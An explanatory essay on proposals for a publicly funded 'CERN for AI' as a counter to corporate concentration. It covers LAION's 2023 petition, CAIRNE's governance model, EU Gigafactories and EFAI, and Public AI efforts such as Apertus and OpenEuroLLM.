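# Public "CERN for AI" proposals as a remedy for corporate concentration in AI

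## The LAION petition and the case for a public AI laboratory

A "CERN for AI" is a proposed publicly funded, multinational institution for AI research, named after the European particle physics laboratory. Its supporters want governments to build advanced AI together and share it, so that a few companies do not control computing power, models and access to them. On 29 March 2023 the German non-profit LAION published a petition for such a laboratory, *Petition for Keeping Up the Progress Tempo on AI Research* (Schuhmann, Nguyen et al., 2023). It warned that universities, government agencies and nations were coming to depend on a few corporations "that operate with little transparency or public accountability". The petition was credited to Christoph Schuhmann, a computer science teacher in Hamburg; Jenia Jitsev, who led a research group at the Jülich Supercomputing Centre; Huu Nguyen; and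 Robert Kaczmarczyk.

LAION was known for LAION-5B, a dataset of image-text pairs that developers used to train image generators such as Stable Diffusion. The LAION-5B paper won an Outstanding Paper Award in 2022 at NeurIPS, a major machine-learning conference. In *Open-source AI*, Hahn put the association's community at about 20,000 people.

The petition responded to an open letter that the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published days earlier. The letter asked laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model. Schuhmann and colleagues called a slowdown "understandable but untenable". They argued that companies and states would continue in secret, while the public researchers who might have checked their work would stop. The blunter text on the signing page, openPetition's *Securing Our Digital Future* (2023), calls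 the pause "misguided" and names Microsoft, OpenAI and Google as monopolists.

### What LAION asked for

The LAION petition was addressed to the European Union, the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and any other willing country. It called for an international, publicly funded, open-source supercomputing facility with at least 100,000 state-of-the-art accelerators, the chips that train and run AI models. Machine learning and supercomputing researchers would operate the facility, and democratically elected institutions in the member countries would oversee it. It would release its models as open source and share the training data with researchers so that they could see what a model had learned from. Researchers can't do this through a company's API, which lets customers send queries to a model without looking inside it.

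They also asked for safety laboratories with defined security levels, like those in biological research. Recognised experts would carry out high-risk work there under rules set by democratic institutions, design countermeasures to dangerous developments, and publish the results.

Hahn reported that JUWELS, the supercomputer at Jülich and one of the largest in Europe, had about 4,000 of the GPUs then standard for AI. LAION was asking for 25 times as many. Jitsev told Hahn that even the big public machines were too small compared with what the industrial laboratories had.

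LAION's cost estimate varied a little. Schuhmann's slides, *Democratizing AI through community organizing*, put 100,000 GPUs at about $5 billion, or $50,000 per chip, presumably including buildings, networking and power. *‘Combat godlike AI with benevolent godlike AI’* (Smith, 2023), an interview with Schuhmann a month after the petition, gave a range of $1 billion to $5 billion. Schuhmann also outlined a board of AI professors, open-source researchers and people from mid-sized business, elected by politicians and scientists. The board would quickly grant computing time to anyone who passed "basic security checks".

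Well-known researchers backed the call, including Jürgen Schmidhuber, Irina Rish and Surya Ganguli. So did Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, and David Ha of Stability AI, whose companies had a business interest in open models. Open Future, a European think tank, welcomed the call in *LAION petitions for a European public AI mission* (2023) as a way to democratise AI through public oversight of development and open release of the technology. It also concluded that governments should build public capacity as well as regulate.

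The LAION petition gathered 3,627 signatures. openPetition's status line lists it as never submitted by the petitioner, although a progress bar on the same page shows a submission date of 1 June 2023, four weeks before the collection closed. Nothing on the page indicates that any government received or answered it.

### The argument, step by step

LAION's case against corporate concentration can be written as a chain of four claims: public money buys shared computing, shared computing yields open models, open models give users an alternative, and that alternative weakens the companies' hold on AI. The petition makes all four claims, though it does not arrange them this way, and its conclusion depends on every one.

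Public money can buy the computing only if governments agree to pay, keep paying as chips age, and can find chips for sale. Chatham House, the London think tank, noted that big scientific collaborations often run late and over budget and that AI chips were in short supply. But it also noted that a computing cluster is modular, so it can grow much faster than a particle collider. Hahn's article cited a forecast from Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, that the best-funded firms would probably be too far ahead to catch from 2025 or 2026. If that was right, LAION's facility had two or three years to get from a petition to a trained model.

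The case for a public laboratory assumes that a lack of computing power was what kept public researchers from building open models. LAION had some evidence for this, having used the public machine at Jülich to train and release openCLIP, an open counterpart to an OpenAI model that matches images with text. GPT-4 was a much larger target, but Schuhmann told Hahn that enough was known to replicate it. In the same article, Jitsev, who co-wrote the petition, was confident about one feature of GPT-4's architecture and called everything else speculation.

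Broad access to the facility is also in tension with using it to train frontier models, those at or near the highest capability reached so far. Schuhmann's slides compare the facility to roads, electricity and water, which serve everyone at once, but training a frontier model ties up a large share of a machine for weeks or months. If a board divided 100,000 accelerators among a thousand projects, the facility would produce many papers but quite possibly no rival to GPT-4. Access may also have to be limited for safety, since some of what the safety laboratories study may be too dangerous to publish, and the petition gives no rule for withholding a model. *International Institutions for Advanced AI (2023)*, a paper on possible global bodies, similarly argues that general-purpose systems can serve harmful ends, which may limit how widely an institution meant to spread access can distribute them.

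Even if the open models are built, they are an alternative only if they are good enough for the job and users can run them. Schuhmann and colleagues expected small and medium-sized firms to adapt the models to their own needs while keeping control of their data and of the weights (the learned numbers that make up a model), which is a real advantage over renting access. But running a large model for many users also takes accelerators. The petition would cover the cost of training the models, but users would still have to pay to run them.

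The argument's last step, that an available alternative would weaken the companies, has the least support. It assumes that their power rests mainly on having better models. Schuhmann himself told Hahn that once Microsoft built GPT-4 into its Office programs, billions of people would immediately be using it. An open model of the same quality would not have that distribution. Open releases also help large companies. Schuhmann's slides list among LAION's accomplishments the use of its earlier dataset, LAION-400M, in Google's Imagen and Meta's Make-A-Video. The argument could still hold, because a company facing a free substitute may have to cut its prices even while it uses parts of that substitute, but openness alone does not guarantee less concentration.

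Some of LAION's other aims are much easier to achieve. Independent researchers could study a large model and its training data as soon as one was open, even if no customers left OpenAI. The laboratory could therefore succeed as science policy without reducing corporate power.

### What CERN is, and how AI borrowed the name

After the Second World War, leading scientists, including Niels Bohr, lobbied European governments for a joint laboratory in particle physics. Twelve states signed CERN's founding convention in Paris in 1953 (Årrestad, *CERN 70*), and the organisation came into being on 29 September 1954. Member states fund it directly; Chatham House counted 23 of them in about 2024. Each state has one vote on the governing council and sends two delegates, one representing its government and one representing national science. The convention also gives CERN the legal privileges of an intergovernmental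 organisation, which protect it from political pressure better than a national laboratory's status would.

CERN's main job is to provide machines that no single country could afford. More than 10,000 scientists and engineers from hundreds of universities and laboratories worked for a decade on its largest machine, the Large Hadron Collider, which physicists used to find the Higgs boson.

This history is decent evidence that states can jointly buy and run very expensive equipment and share the results. It offers almost no evidence for the later steps of LAION's argument. CERN had no commercial rival in 1954, so it never had to win users from one or keep pace with one.

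The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus made the comparison to CERN in a 2017 essay for The New York Times. He thought academic laboratories were too small to gather the necessary range of talent and industrial ones too focused on short-term results, so he proposed an international mission to teach machines to read. He also raised the issue of concentration, arguing that the mission would do more good if it made AI "a public good, rather than the property of a privileged few". He cited OpenAI, which then had about 50 staff, as an open effort too small for the task.

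Stix (2021), in a survey of European AI policy, traced the phrase "CERN for AI" to Marcus alone and described the proposal's status as "unclear". But the Confederation of Laboratories for Artificial Intelligence Research in Europe (CLAIRE, later CAIRNE) has used the label since 2018, according to its *CERN for AI*. A second group, ELLIS, wanted a network of laboratories modelled on the European Molecular Biology Laboratory and was competing with CLAIRE for the same limited EU money. *How to lobby for large international science projects*, which draws on interviews with people involved, concludes that borrowing CERN's name partly backfired, because ELLIS had no reason to support a rival and critics, some of them ELLIS members, argued that the comparison made no sense for AI.

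The name has since spread to projects with little in common. LAION used it to mean a counterweight to companies. The version that Chatham House examined is an international safety institute that would test companies' models and might build none of its own. Ian Hogarth, then chair of the UK's AI Safety Institute, argued for an international research institution of roughly this kind. Such an institute would need privileged access to the leading companies' systems, so it would depend on the firms that LAION wanted users to be free of.

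In Brussels, the label "CERN for AI" usually refers to European competitiveness. *CERN for AI*, by Juijn, Pataki and colleagues, presents the laboratory as "the EU's seat at the table". In July 2024 Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, proposed a European AI Research Council that would pool resources as CERN does. Centre for Future Generations' *Why EU’s AI development needs a CERN moment* welcomed the plan. Science|Business' *The European Commission is playing with words* angrily objects to the Commission's use of the name, arguing that nothing in its initiatives resembles CERN.

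Others mean a joint project at the frontier. Brundage, in *My recent lecture at Berkeley*, would merge existing frontier efforts into one secure and transparent project, while the Future of Life Institute (2024) described a single facility for frontier training runs, with an international agency to supervise the release of models. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development (2025)* proposes a partnership of mid-sized "bridge powers", on the grounds that the United States controls about 75% of the world's AI computing capacity, China 15% and the EU 5%. People use "CERN for AI" for both a merger of the leading developers and a coalition of countries outside the leading two, although these would have nearly opposite effects on who holds power.

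The number of such proposals is hard to establish. A forum reply drafted with an AI model, by the same author as *A CERN for AI is a distraction*, credits the Simon Institute, a policy organisation in Geneva, with cataloguing 14 proposals and 3 existing projects. These figures are second-hand and deserve some caution, but the four meanings of "CERN for AI" that the reply distinguishes match the proposals themselves.

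### The access cut-off of June 2026

LAION warned about dependence on companies but said little about the governments that have power over them. On 12 June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, by any foreign national. According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), the order applied inside and outside the United States and covered the company's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer, including Americans. Its other models stayed available. A US official confirmed that the Commerce Department had sent the letter ordering the suspension, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026).

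So the common description that Washington cut Europeans off is true but too narrow. The order itself barred Europeans, among others, and the European Commission objected within two days. Euronews summarized the Commission's position in the headline *US export controls on Anthropic 'should not be discriminatory,' EU Commission warns* (2026).

The government had learned of a way around Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic replied that the technique exposed only minor, already known software flaws, which other public models could also find. Stanciuc (2026) reported in *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* that the Commerce Department then lifted the controls and that access began to return on 1 July. Fable 5 came back gradually. According to the summary in MLex's *Anthropic says US government lifts export controls on Fable 5, Mythos 5* (2026), Mythos 5 was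 cleared for release to US organisations.

The interruption did limited damage, since it lasted under three weeks and older models kept running. It adds to LAION's case by showing that anyone who relies on an American company's hosted model also relies on the American government. LAION did not want society to depend on "the benevolence of these powerful entities", but in June 2026 the company's good intentions were not enough, because it wanted to serve its foreign customers and was not free to.

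This strengthens the argument for open weights, since a letter to a developer cannot switch off a copy already on a user's own machines. But a private company's open model gives the same protection, so the episode is weaker evidence for a *public* laboratory. It is also a problem for LAION's list of founders, which included the United States. A shared facility protects its members from a cut-off only if no single member can order one, which depends on the treaty and on which country hosts the machines.

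## Who would own, fund and govern the laboratory

A shared laboratory can limit corporate power only if companies do not control it through its board, budget or machines. LAION asked for public money and democratic oversight but did not say what legal form the facility would take. CAIRNE has gone further. Under its former name, CLAIRE, it called for publicly owned and operated AI infrastructure, and it has since set out the features that made CERN work.

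### CAIRNE's six attributes

Holger Hoos and Morten Irgens, chair and deputy chair of CAIRNE's board, trace CERN's success to six attributes, each of which protects a public laboratory against a different kind of failure.

CERN is based on an international treaty, which gives it political legitimacy and financial stability. A country must formally withdraw to leave the treaty, and the other members stay bound by it, whereas a minister can drop a grant programme at the next budget.

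CERN is also independent of direct control by industry, by any single nation and by bodies such as the European Commission. Hoos and Irgens say that it takes only public money, to protect its decisions from private interests. A company that pays a large part of a budget can influence decisions without a seat on the board, because the board knows the company could withdraw its money. Independence is the only one of the six attributes aimed directly at corporate control, but CERN no longer keeps strictly to public funding. In December 2025 it announced pledges of about €860 million from private donors towards a proposed new collider.

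Pairing a scientific delegate with a political one from each country balances scientific ambition against political realities. It reduces the risk that officials will share out contracts among their countries, or that scientists will plan machines no finance ministry would pay for. The pairing offers less protection against company influence in AI than in particle physics, because many senior AI academics also work for companies or have done so.

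Member states fund CERN under a treaty, so it can plan decades ahead despite changes of government. An AI laboratory would need this stability even more, because its chips would become outdated within a few years and it would have to keep replacing them.

Putting everything on one physical site is meant to avoid scattering resources. In a 2023 article, Hoos and Irgens complained that the Commission's AI spending in effect went back to the member states through many small, unconnected investments. Whether AI needs a single site is disputed.

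Researchers come to CERN from across Europe for a time and then return to their home institutions. This keeps the laboratory from permanently taking talent from its members, and it spreads what people learn there. CERN's founders were responding to the departure of scientists to the United States. But companies can still offer higher salaries, and CAIRNE's researchers could leave for Google instead of returning home.

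In July 2024, press reports put the cost of CAIRNE's version at €100 billion. That figure may be unreliable, since Hoos and Irgens give no budget in either article.

### A cheaper and more commercial blueprint

In a blueprint written for the Centre for Future Generations (CFG), Juijn, Pataki and colleagues propose a laboratory costing €30–35 billion over three years. That is about a third of the figure reported for CAIRNE's version, but at least six times LAION's highest estimate for its facility.

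Their laboratory would be a Joint Undertaking, a body that the EU can create to carry out research programmes under Article 187 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU). EuroHPC, which runs the EU's supercomputing programme, is one. The member states' ministers can set up such a body by EU regulation, without a new treaty that national parliaments would have to ratify. This saves time, which matters a lot if the companies are pulling ahead. However, the laboratory would lose some independence, because a Joint Undertaking operates within the EU's institutions and budget, and CAIRNE wants a laboratory that the Commission does not control.

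CFG's blueprint also allows private co-funding from companies that pass screening and accept set terms. It includes expected income from licences and from renting out computing power. CAIRNE's proposal excludes company funding altogether.

The case for CFG's approach is that governments may never pay €30 billion by themselves, and an unfunded laboratory would do nothing about concentration. But relying partly on licence fees would give the laboratory a reason not to give its best models away, and renting out chips would give it a reason to favour its largest customers. Screening investors does not remove either incentive. Firm rules on what the laboratory must release and how much capacity it may rent out would do more to counter them.

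The blueprint proposes one hub for talent and between one and five separate hubs for computing. This would keep most of what CAIRNE wants from a single site, because researchers would still work together while the chips went wherever power was available.

### The Commission's version

At the AI Action Summit in Paris in February 2025, von der Leyen said that she had "launched the idea of a CERN of AI". The Commission later described two of its programmes as "akin to a CERN for AI": the AI Gigafactories, a set of very large computing centres, and AI for Science. Hoos and Irgens describe AI for Science as largely a bundle of calls for proposals under Horizon Europe, the EU's research programme. They object that the Commission has taken over a popular idea and changed its meaning.

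The European Commission's central AI for Science project is RAISE, the Resource for AI Science in Europe, which it launched in November 2025 as a virtual institute. ERA Portal Austria (2025) reported a €3 million coordination grant alongside the launch, and a plan to double Horizon Europe's yearly spending on AI to more than €3 billion. The planned sum is large, but it would be distributed through research calls, the kind of spending that CAIRNE wanted a single institution to replace.

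RAISE also depends on companies for some of its resources. In October 2026 the Commission opened it to in-kind pledges, such as access to models, computing capacity and software licences. According to The Brussels Times' *EU initiative pushes AI tools for science but demands ethical research* (2026), the first contributors included Nvidia, Google DeepMind and the French AI developer Mistral. They had to show support for science beyond their direct commercial interests. Researchers benefit from these donations, but a scientist who builds a project on a donated Google model still depends on Google.

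### Who pays for an AI Gigafactory

The Gigafactories are much larger. On 30 July 2026 the Commission invited bids for seven of them, each with at least 100,000 advanced AI chips, which is at least as many as LAION had requested. McNeil (2026) reported in *EU lays out $11.4 billion for 7 AI gigafactories* that the Commission was offering €10 billion of public money and hoped to attract €20 billion of private investment. The Commission estimates that a Gigafactory needs at least €4 billion to €5 billion of investment, or €40,000 to €50,000 per chip, which is similar to the $50,000 Schuhmann had allowed.

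Under the tender terms described in Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026), private consortia finance, build and own each facility. EU law allowed public bodies to support a Gigafactory either by helping to pay for the computing equipment or by promising to buy time on it, but the tender uses only the promise to buy. Public bodies start paying once the facility works, in return for a guaranteed share of its computing time.

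The EU's purchases may not exceed 17 percent of the cost of the computing infrastructure, and the participating states must at least match them. If the EU buys the maximum and the states match it exactly, public purchases cover 34 percent of the cost. A site with €4 billion of computing equipment would then get €680 million from the EU and the same from the states, or €1.36 billion in total. Seven such sites would get about €9.5 billion, close to the €10 billion the Commission announced.

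Most of that money is not yet certain. The EU has committed €1 billion from its 2021–2027 budget, and a further €4 billion depends on the next budget. If the EU contributed up to the cap, €1 billion would cover its share of about one and a half sites of this size. The European Investment Bank might add loans. ERA Portal Austria reported that the bank agreed in December 2025 to advise the consortia, with a view to possible co-financing.

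A reasonable argument for buying computing time instead of machines is that the consortium carries the risk of construction running late or chips aging faster than expected, and taxpayers pay only for computing that exists. But when the contract ends, the public owns none of the machines. The contract also makes a private investment safer, and the tender documents promise operators "exceptional revenue predictability".

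The consortia must also find customers for the rest of their capacity. The tender lets hyperscalers (the largest cloud companies, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google) act as anchor customers, whose large early contracts help make a site viable. These cloud companies may keep control over the services they run there, and those services may fall outside the site's sovereignty conditions. Open Future objects that the customers big enough to fill a Gigafactory will probably include the companies whose dominance the policy is supposed to reduce.

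The Commission reasons that large customers make a new facility viable, especially in its first phase, when European demand may be too small. The Commission's impact assessment for a separate law on cloud and AI notes that data centre operators often lease new capacity to Amazon, Microsoft and Google because those contracts pay back the investment sooner. Bidders must also explain how they will widen their customer base over time.

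The explanation is plausible, but it largely supports Open Future's point. If a Gigafactory cannot open without Microsoft as a tenant, Microsoft has considerable influence over the operator, whoever owns the building. Public researchers would still have their guaranteed share, so the likelier harm is that European subsidies help expand an American cloud provider. The tender permits this outcome, but a consortium with enough European customers could avoid it.

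Open Future also questions building seven huge sites ahead of demand, which assumes that European companies and researchers will need this kind of computing and pushes them towards AI that requires it. In *Redirecting Europe's AI Industrial Policy* (2024), the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation critical of large technology companies, warned more broadly that public investment justified by competitiveness can entrench the dominant firms unless governments decide what public interest it serves and attach conditions. The Gigafactory tender attaches some conditions, including the guaranteed public share, but its exception for hyperscalers is the sort of gap that AI Now had in mind.

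### EFAI

The European Future AI Initiative (EFAI) looks more like a laboratory. Finland, France, Germany, Italy, Luxembourg, the Netherlands and Poland launched it with the European Commission in Paris on 2 December 2026. The Élysée's announcement, *Europe Launches EFAI* (2026), describes an open, non-profit research laboratory for projects that are too long-term for venture capital and require too much computing and engineering for universities.

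The lab seems to have grown out of the European Frontier AI Initiative, a plan by France, Germany and the Commission that CFG expected to start in the first quarter of 2026. *Europe’s planned pioneering AI lab attracts backing of 30 researchers* (Bertuzzi, 2026) gave late March as the launch date. By February the planners had research priorities, including AI agents and models that learn how the physical world behaves, but had not settled funding, location or leadership, according to *EU frontier AI lab initiative will focus on agentic AI, reinforced learning* (Bertuzzi, 2026). If the lab and the initiative are the same project, it launched about eight months late. It has not yet begun work, and *EU countries team up with private sector on AI frontier research lab* (Telecompaper) puts the start of operations in the second quarter of 2027.

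EFAI is planned as a European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC). OECD's *European Digital Infrastructure Consortium (EDIC)* (2025) describes this as an instrument to speed up and simplify projects that involve several EU countries. The Commission establishes each EDIC. In October 2025 it established one for shared digital infrastructure, according to NL Digital Government's *EC launches DC-EDIC to strengthen digital sovereignty* (2025). An EDIC gives member states a common legal body without the years a treaty might take, but it does not bind them as a treaty would. The Commission has promised to fast-track approval.

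EFAI departs furthest from CAIRNE's model in its funding. The founders speak of more than €1 billion to start, and private partners have initially committed €800 million over five years. The partners include Schwarz Digits, the technology arm of the German group that owns the supermarket chain Lidl, and the American chip designer AMD. Companies may therefore provide up to four-fifths of the starting funds.

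The states plan to contribute mainly computing time, 100 million GPU-hours a year for five years. At an illustrative price of €2 per GPU-hour, that would be worth €200 million a year, or €1 billion in total, somewhat more than the private contribution. The public contribution is also less certain, because the announcement says that the countries are "planning" to provide it, and Paperjam's *IA* reported that each state's exact commitment was still open.

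EFAI's private partners are not the companies that LAION worried about. Schwarz Digits competes with the American hyperscalers in cloud services, and AMD is Nvidia's main challenger in AI chips, so both would gain from a less concentrated market. AMD also has an interest in the laboratory's purchasing, because it would gain if public laboratories bought more of its chips. Non-profit status stops the partners from taking out profits, but they could still steer research towards their own products. Whether they can do so depends on the board and on who can replace the private money after five years.

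EFAI's commitment to open science is also looser than LAION's demand for open models, because a laboratory can publish its papers and much of its code while keeping the weights of its best model private. EFAI is meant to produce start-ups as well, and a large company could later buy one.

Measured against CAIRNE's attributes, EFAI does somewhat better than the Gigafactories, though neither fully meets any of the six.

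| CAIRNE's attribute | EFAI | AI Gigafactories |
|---|---|---|
| Treaty basis | No: an EDIC, which the Commission establishes | No: an EU regulation and purchase contracts |
| Independent, with public money only | No: €800 million from private partners | No: private consortia own and finance the sites |
| Paired scientific and political delegates | Undecided: the EDIC still needs approval | No: the consortia run the sites |
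| Large, stable, long-term funding | Partly: five-year pledges, but states' shares are still open | Partly: the EU has committed €1 billion, and €4 billion awaits the next budget |
| One physical site | Partly: one laboratory, using computing from several countries | No: seven sites |
| Rotation of researchers | Undecided: the stated aim is to keep talent in Europe | No: users buy computing time |

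EFAI's two undecided rows are easy to underestimate. Piotr Sankowski, who heads the Polish research institute IDEAS, sits on EFAI's advisory committee, according to Benchmark.pl's *Europa chce rzucić wyzwanie USA i Chinom* (2026). Scientists who only advise have less power than CERN's scientific delegates, who sit on its governing council. If the EDIC's statutes gave votes to scientists and governments but not to companies, EFAI would come close to fulfilling the purpose of CAIRNE's funding rule while still taking private money.

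### How much computing this buys

One accelerator running all year supplies 8,760 GPU-hours, so EFAI's 100 million hours a year would equal about 11,400 accelerators running continuously (or about 12,700 running 90 percent of the time). That is about a ninth of the 100,000 accelerators LAION had asked for. A Gigafactory with 100,000 chips could supply 876 million hours a year.

The leading companies are even further ahead. Anthropic announced in October 2025 that it would have access to up to one million of Google's AI chips, with more than a gigawatt of capacity due to come online in 2026. That maximum is almost 90 times the number of chips EFAI would have, though it describes one company's supply and not the size of a single cluster.

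These comparisons count only chips, and a new accelerator can do several times as much work per hour as one from 2023. EFAI may have well over a ninth of the computing power that LAION had in mind if it gets time on recent machines. It will have less if it gets spare hours on older national supercomputers, and it may not be able to use them all for one large training run. Either way, 11,400 accelerators are enough for serious research and training sizeable models, but probably not to match the largest companies' scale.

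None of these ownership models removes the dependence on chip suppliers. Stan (2026) pointed out in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories'* that the Gigafactories' chips would still be American, and the same would almost certainly be true of a laboratory that met all six of CAIRNE's conditions. Public ownership would protect installed machines from an order like the one in June 2026, but it would not guarantee delivery of the next generation.

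## Public AI: open models and public services

Even a well-governed laboratory won't reduce corporate concentration unless people use its models. LAION mostly planned to encourage use by releasing the models openly. The Public AI movement, a loose network of researchers, non-profits and public developers, has given more thought to how finished models reach users.

### What counts as Public AI

*An Alternative to Regulation* (Vincent, Bau and colleagues, 2023) defines public AI as publicly usable AI models that governments or other public bodies fund, provide and govern. It presents public AI as a complement to regulation as well as an alternative, because officials who have built and run a model know things that an outside regulator doesn't.

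The white paper *Public AI* (Public AI Network, 2024) sets out three features of public AI. Everyone can use essential capabilities free or at cost, the public has ultimate control over development, and the funding stops companies from later restricting access to what the public paid for. The network says that, as far as it knows, the phrase "Public AI" comes from a 2023 essay by Bruce Schneier, a security technologist, and Nathan Sanders, a data scientist.

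The white paper's definition is less strict about funding. Where state ownership isn't feasible, it allows philanthropic money and partnerships with companies, provided that the funders can't take control. A non-profit can therefore provide Public AI, as one already does.

### A public option, an agency or a library

Vincent and colleagues suggest several forms of public AI, including a public option, in which a public body or its contractor runs a language model service alongside commercial ones for anyone to use. The Public AI Network expects this to set a floor for price and quality across the market.

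The effect depends on how good the public model is. Suppose a commercial model is worth €30 a month to a user, and a public model is worth €20 and costs €2. The user gains €18 from the public model, so the company can charge up to €12 without losing the user. If the public model is worth only €5, the company can charge up to €27. Vincent and colleagues accept that an uncompetitive public service risks irrelevance, although it might still be useful for science and for training officials.

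A national AI agency would resemble a national health service, in that the state would employ the developers and run the models for citizens and its own departments. The agency would put pressure on companies partly through public purchasing, since a ministry that uses the agency's model can stop paying for a commercial licence. Its engineers would also know what a model costs to run, which would help the government negotiate with companies.

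Library-like organisations would offer self-service access to many models and help people use them, without needing to train their own. They would make it easier to compare providers and switch between them, but they could offer only models that others had made. If these were mainly Google's and Alibaba's open models, the organisations would spread those companies' products.

The Public AI Network also compares a full public service to the BBC, which has competed with commercial broadcasters for decades under a public-interest charter. The BBC is a good example of a public institution that people choose to use, but it had advantages that a public AI service lacks. It had a monopoly on British television until 1955, and the law made households with a television pay for it. An extra viewer also costs a broadcaster almost nothing, whereas every answer from a language model uses computing power,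 so an AI service's budget has to grow with its audience.

### What a departing customer needs

The word "open" covers several things, which help a customer leave a private provider in different ways.

Open weights let users run and adapt their own copy of a model, safe from a cut-off like the one in June 2026, but users need suitable machines and someone to maintain them. The weights of the larger Apertus model, described below, take up 132 GB, far more than an ordinary laptop can hold in memory. EPFL's *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* describes how a local firm, Artificialy, adapted the smaller, more manageable model for the Swiss canton, which can now translate sensitive documents without sending them to a commercial provider.

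Open training data and code help people who want to check, repair or rebuild a model, but do little for a customer at the moment of switching. A representative of AI Singapore, a government programme, told Swissinfo (*Has Swiss AI model Apertus lived up to the hype?*) that it chose Apertus as the basis for one version of its SEA-LION models because its researchers wanted to know exactly what data the model had been trained on. Another institution could also continue the work if the original developers stopped, though retraining from scratch would take millions of GPU-hours.

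A running service helps people who have only a web browser, and it can also suit developers. The Public AI Inference Utility, which offers Apertus to the public, accepts requests in the same format as OpenAI's service, so software built for one needs few changes to use the other. But users of a running service again depend on its operator, who can change the model or run out of money. They are much safer if the weights are also open, because they can use the same model elsewhere.

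### Apertus

Apertus is the most developed example of Public AI. Two Swiss federal universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, and the national supercomputing centre, CSCS, released the model in September 2025 in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training). They trained it on 15 trillion tokens (fragments of text) in more than 1,000 languages and left out websites whose owners had opted out of AI training.

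Apertus's main training run took about 6 million GPU-hours, according to the technical report, *Apertus* (2025). In *Rewiring Democracy Now*, Sanders and Schneier (2026) estimate that the total was perhaps 10 million with experiments, and that the computing cost between $36 million and $100 million. They assumed commercial rates of $6 to $10 per GPU-hour; at $2, the cost would be $12 million to $20 million. Even $100 million is a tenth of LAION's lowest estimate for its proposed facility, although Switzerland already owned the supercomputer. About 20 researchers worked mainly on Apertus for six months, and some 80 others contributed.

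Version 1.5, released in July 2026, also accepts images and audio and has an optional mode for reasoning before answering. *Apertus 1.5* (Xu, Turki and colleagues, 2026) compares the larger model with other open models, with the reasoning mode off. The scores are percentages.

| Test | Apertus 1.5 (70B) | OLMo 3.1 (32B) | Gemma 4 (31B) | Qwen3.5 (27B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge (MMLU) | 76.5 | 80.1 | 90.5 | 89.5 |
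| Mathematics (MATH-500) | 64.0 | 79.6 | 96.4 | 89.6 |
| Programming (HumanEval) | 70.3 | 86.9 | 92.0 | 96.2 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | 87.8 | 86.7 | 90.9 | 88.0 |
| Questions about Switzerland (SwitzerlandQA) | 69.8 | 61.4 | 77.8 | 74.3 |

Google and Alibaba publish the weights of their Gemma and Qwen models, but not the full training data. These models have fewer than half as many parameters as Apertus, which should make them cheaper to run, and they score higher on every test in the table, even the one about Switzerland. The best closed models are further ahead. A manager at Artificialy estimated that Apertus was about two years behind the leading American models when it launched.

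Full openness explains only part of this gap. OLMo, from the American non-profit Allen Institute for AI, is also fully open and does much better than Apertus in mathematics and programming. With reasoning switched on, OLMo scored 78.8 percent on the 2025 problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, against 21.7 percent for the larger Apertus model. The Swiss team had other goals, including stricter rules on data and much broader language coverage, and CSCS (2026) made clear that the team had never planned to compete with the companies' frontier models.

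Apertus does best in areas that companies have little commercial reason to serve. Human raters gave the smaller model's translations from German into Sursilvan, a variety of Romansh, 77 out of 100, and gave those of a similarly sized model from the French company Mistral zero.

These results weaken the argument that a public model will hold down prices. Google's and Alibaba's free models are better than the public model and already limit what other companies can charge. At its current quality, a public model is more useful as insurance in case companies stop releasing their weights. The Public AI Network's white paper cites Meta's refusal in 2024 to release a new Llama model in the EU.

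### Who uses Apertus

Users had downloaded Apertus more than four million times by its first anniversary, according to Swissinfo, but downloads are a poor measure of use. The project's community lead knew of at least 70 deployments and more than 100 derivative models. Ticino's translation service uses Apertus, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of cantonal parliament transcripts. Liip, a Zurich digital agency, tested it for answering citizens' questions but had not used it for any client, mainly because its answers did not stick closely enough to the sources.

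The Public AI Inference Utility is open to anyone, and the smaller model requires no login, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). Metagov, a non-profit, runs the service with money from Mozilla, the Future of Life Institute and an arts funder. Public AI reported more than 15,000 users in the first week. Two months later the team counted 1,534 active users but called the figure "not very reliable", according to Hugging Face's *meeting 2025-11-10* (2025). Even ten times that number would be a tiny fraction of the users of commercial services.

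Public AI's *Behind the scenes* describes a plan to serve both Apertus models from 24 GPUs in Zurich, using about $124,000 in computing credits over three months. At that rate, computing would cost roughly $500,000 a year, which almost any government could afford. Finding a permanent funder is harder. Public AI's *About the Inference Utility* (2025) lists donated computing time and advertising as support for free access, and the organization hopes for state contributions later. The same document explains that a non-profit does this work because national supercomputing centres are not set up to serve the public around the clock.

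Apertus only weakly meets the white paper's requirement for public control. Its developers wrote a charter of values for the model and surveyed about 140 Swiss residents on the charter, but Sanders and Schneier found that the developers deliberately kept the project largely independent of political institutions.

### OpenEuroLLM

OpenEuroLLM, the EU's closest counterpart to Apertus, is a consortium of 20 universities, companies and computing centres that aims to build open models for all the official EU languages. Charles University in Prague coordinates the project, and AMD Silo AI co-leads it. AMD Silo AI's parent company, the chip designer AMD, also backs EFAI. LAION helped build one of OpenEuroLLM's datasets.

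In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a grant of more than 10 million GPU-hours on four European supercomputers. That is about as much as Apertus 1.0 used, and a tenth of what EFAI's founders plan to provide each year. OpenEuroLLM later warned in *First year progress and next steps* (2026) that the final models would need more GPU-hours.

The consortium released its first official model, Prelude 9B, on 2 December 2026, the day EFAI launched. Training used 1,024 GPUs and about 10 trillion tokens. By a common rule of thumb (six calculations per parameter per token), this took roughly a twelfth of the computation used for the larger Apertus 1.0 model. OpenEuroLLM's *Prelude 9B* reports that the model is among the strongest of the open models tested on multilingual benchmarks and broadly competitive in English with fully open models of similar size, which puts it well short of the frontier.

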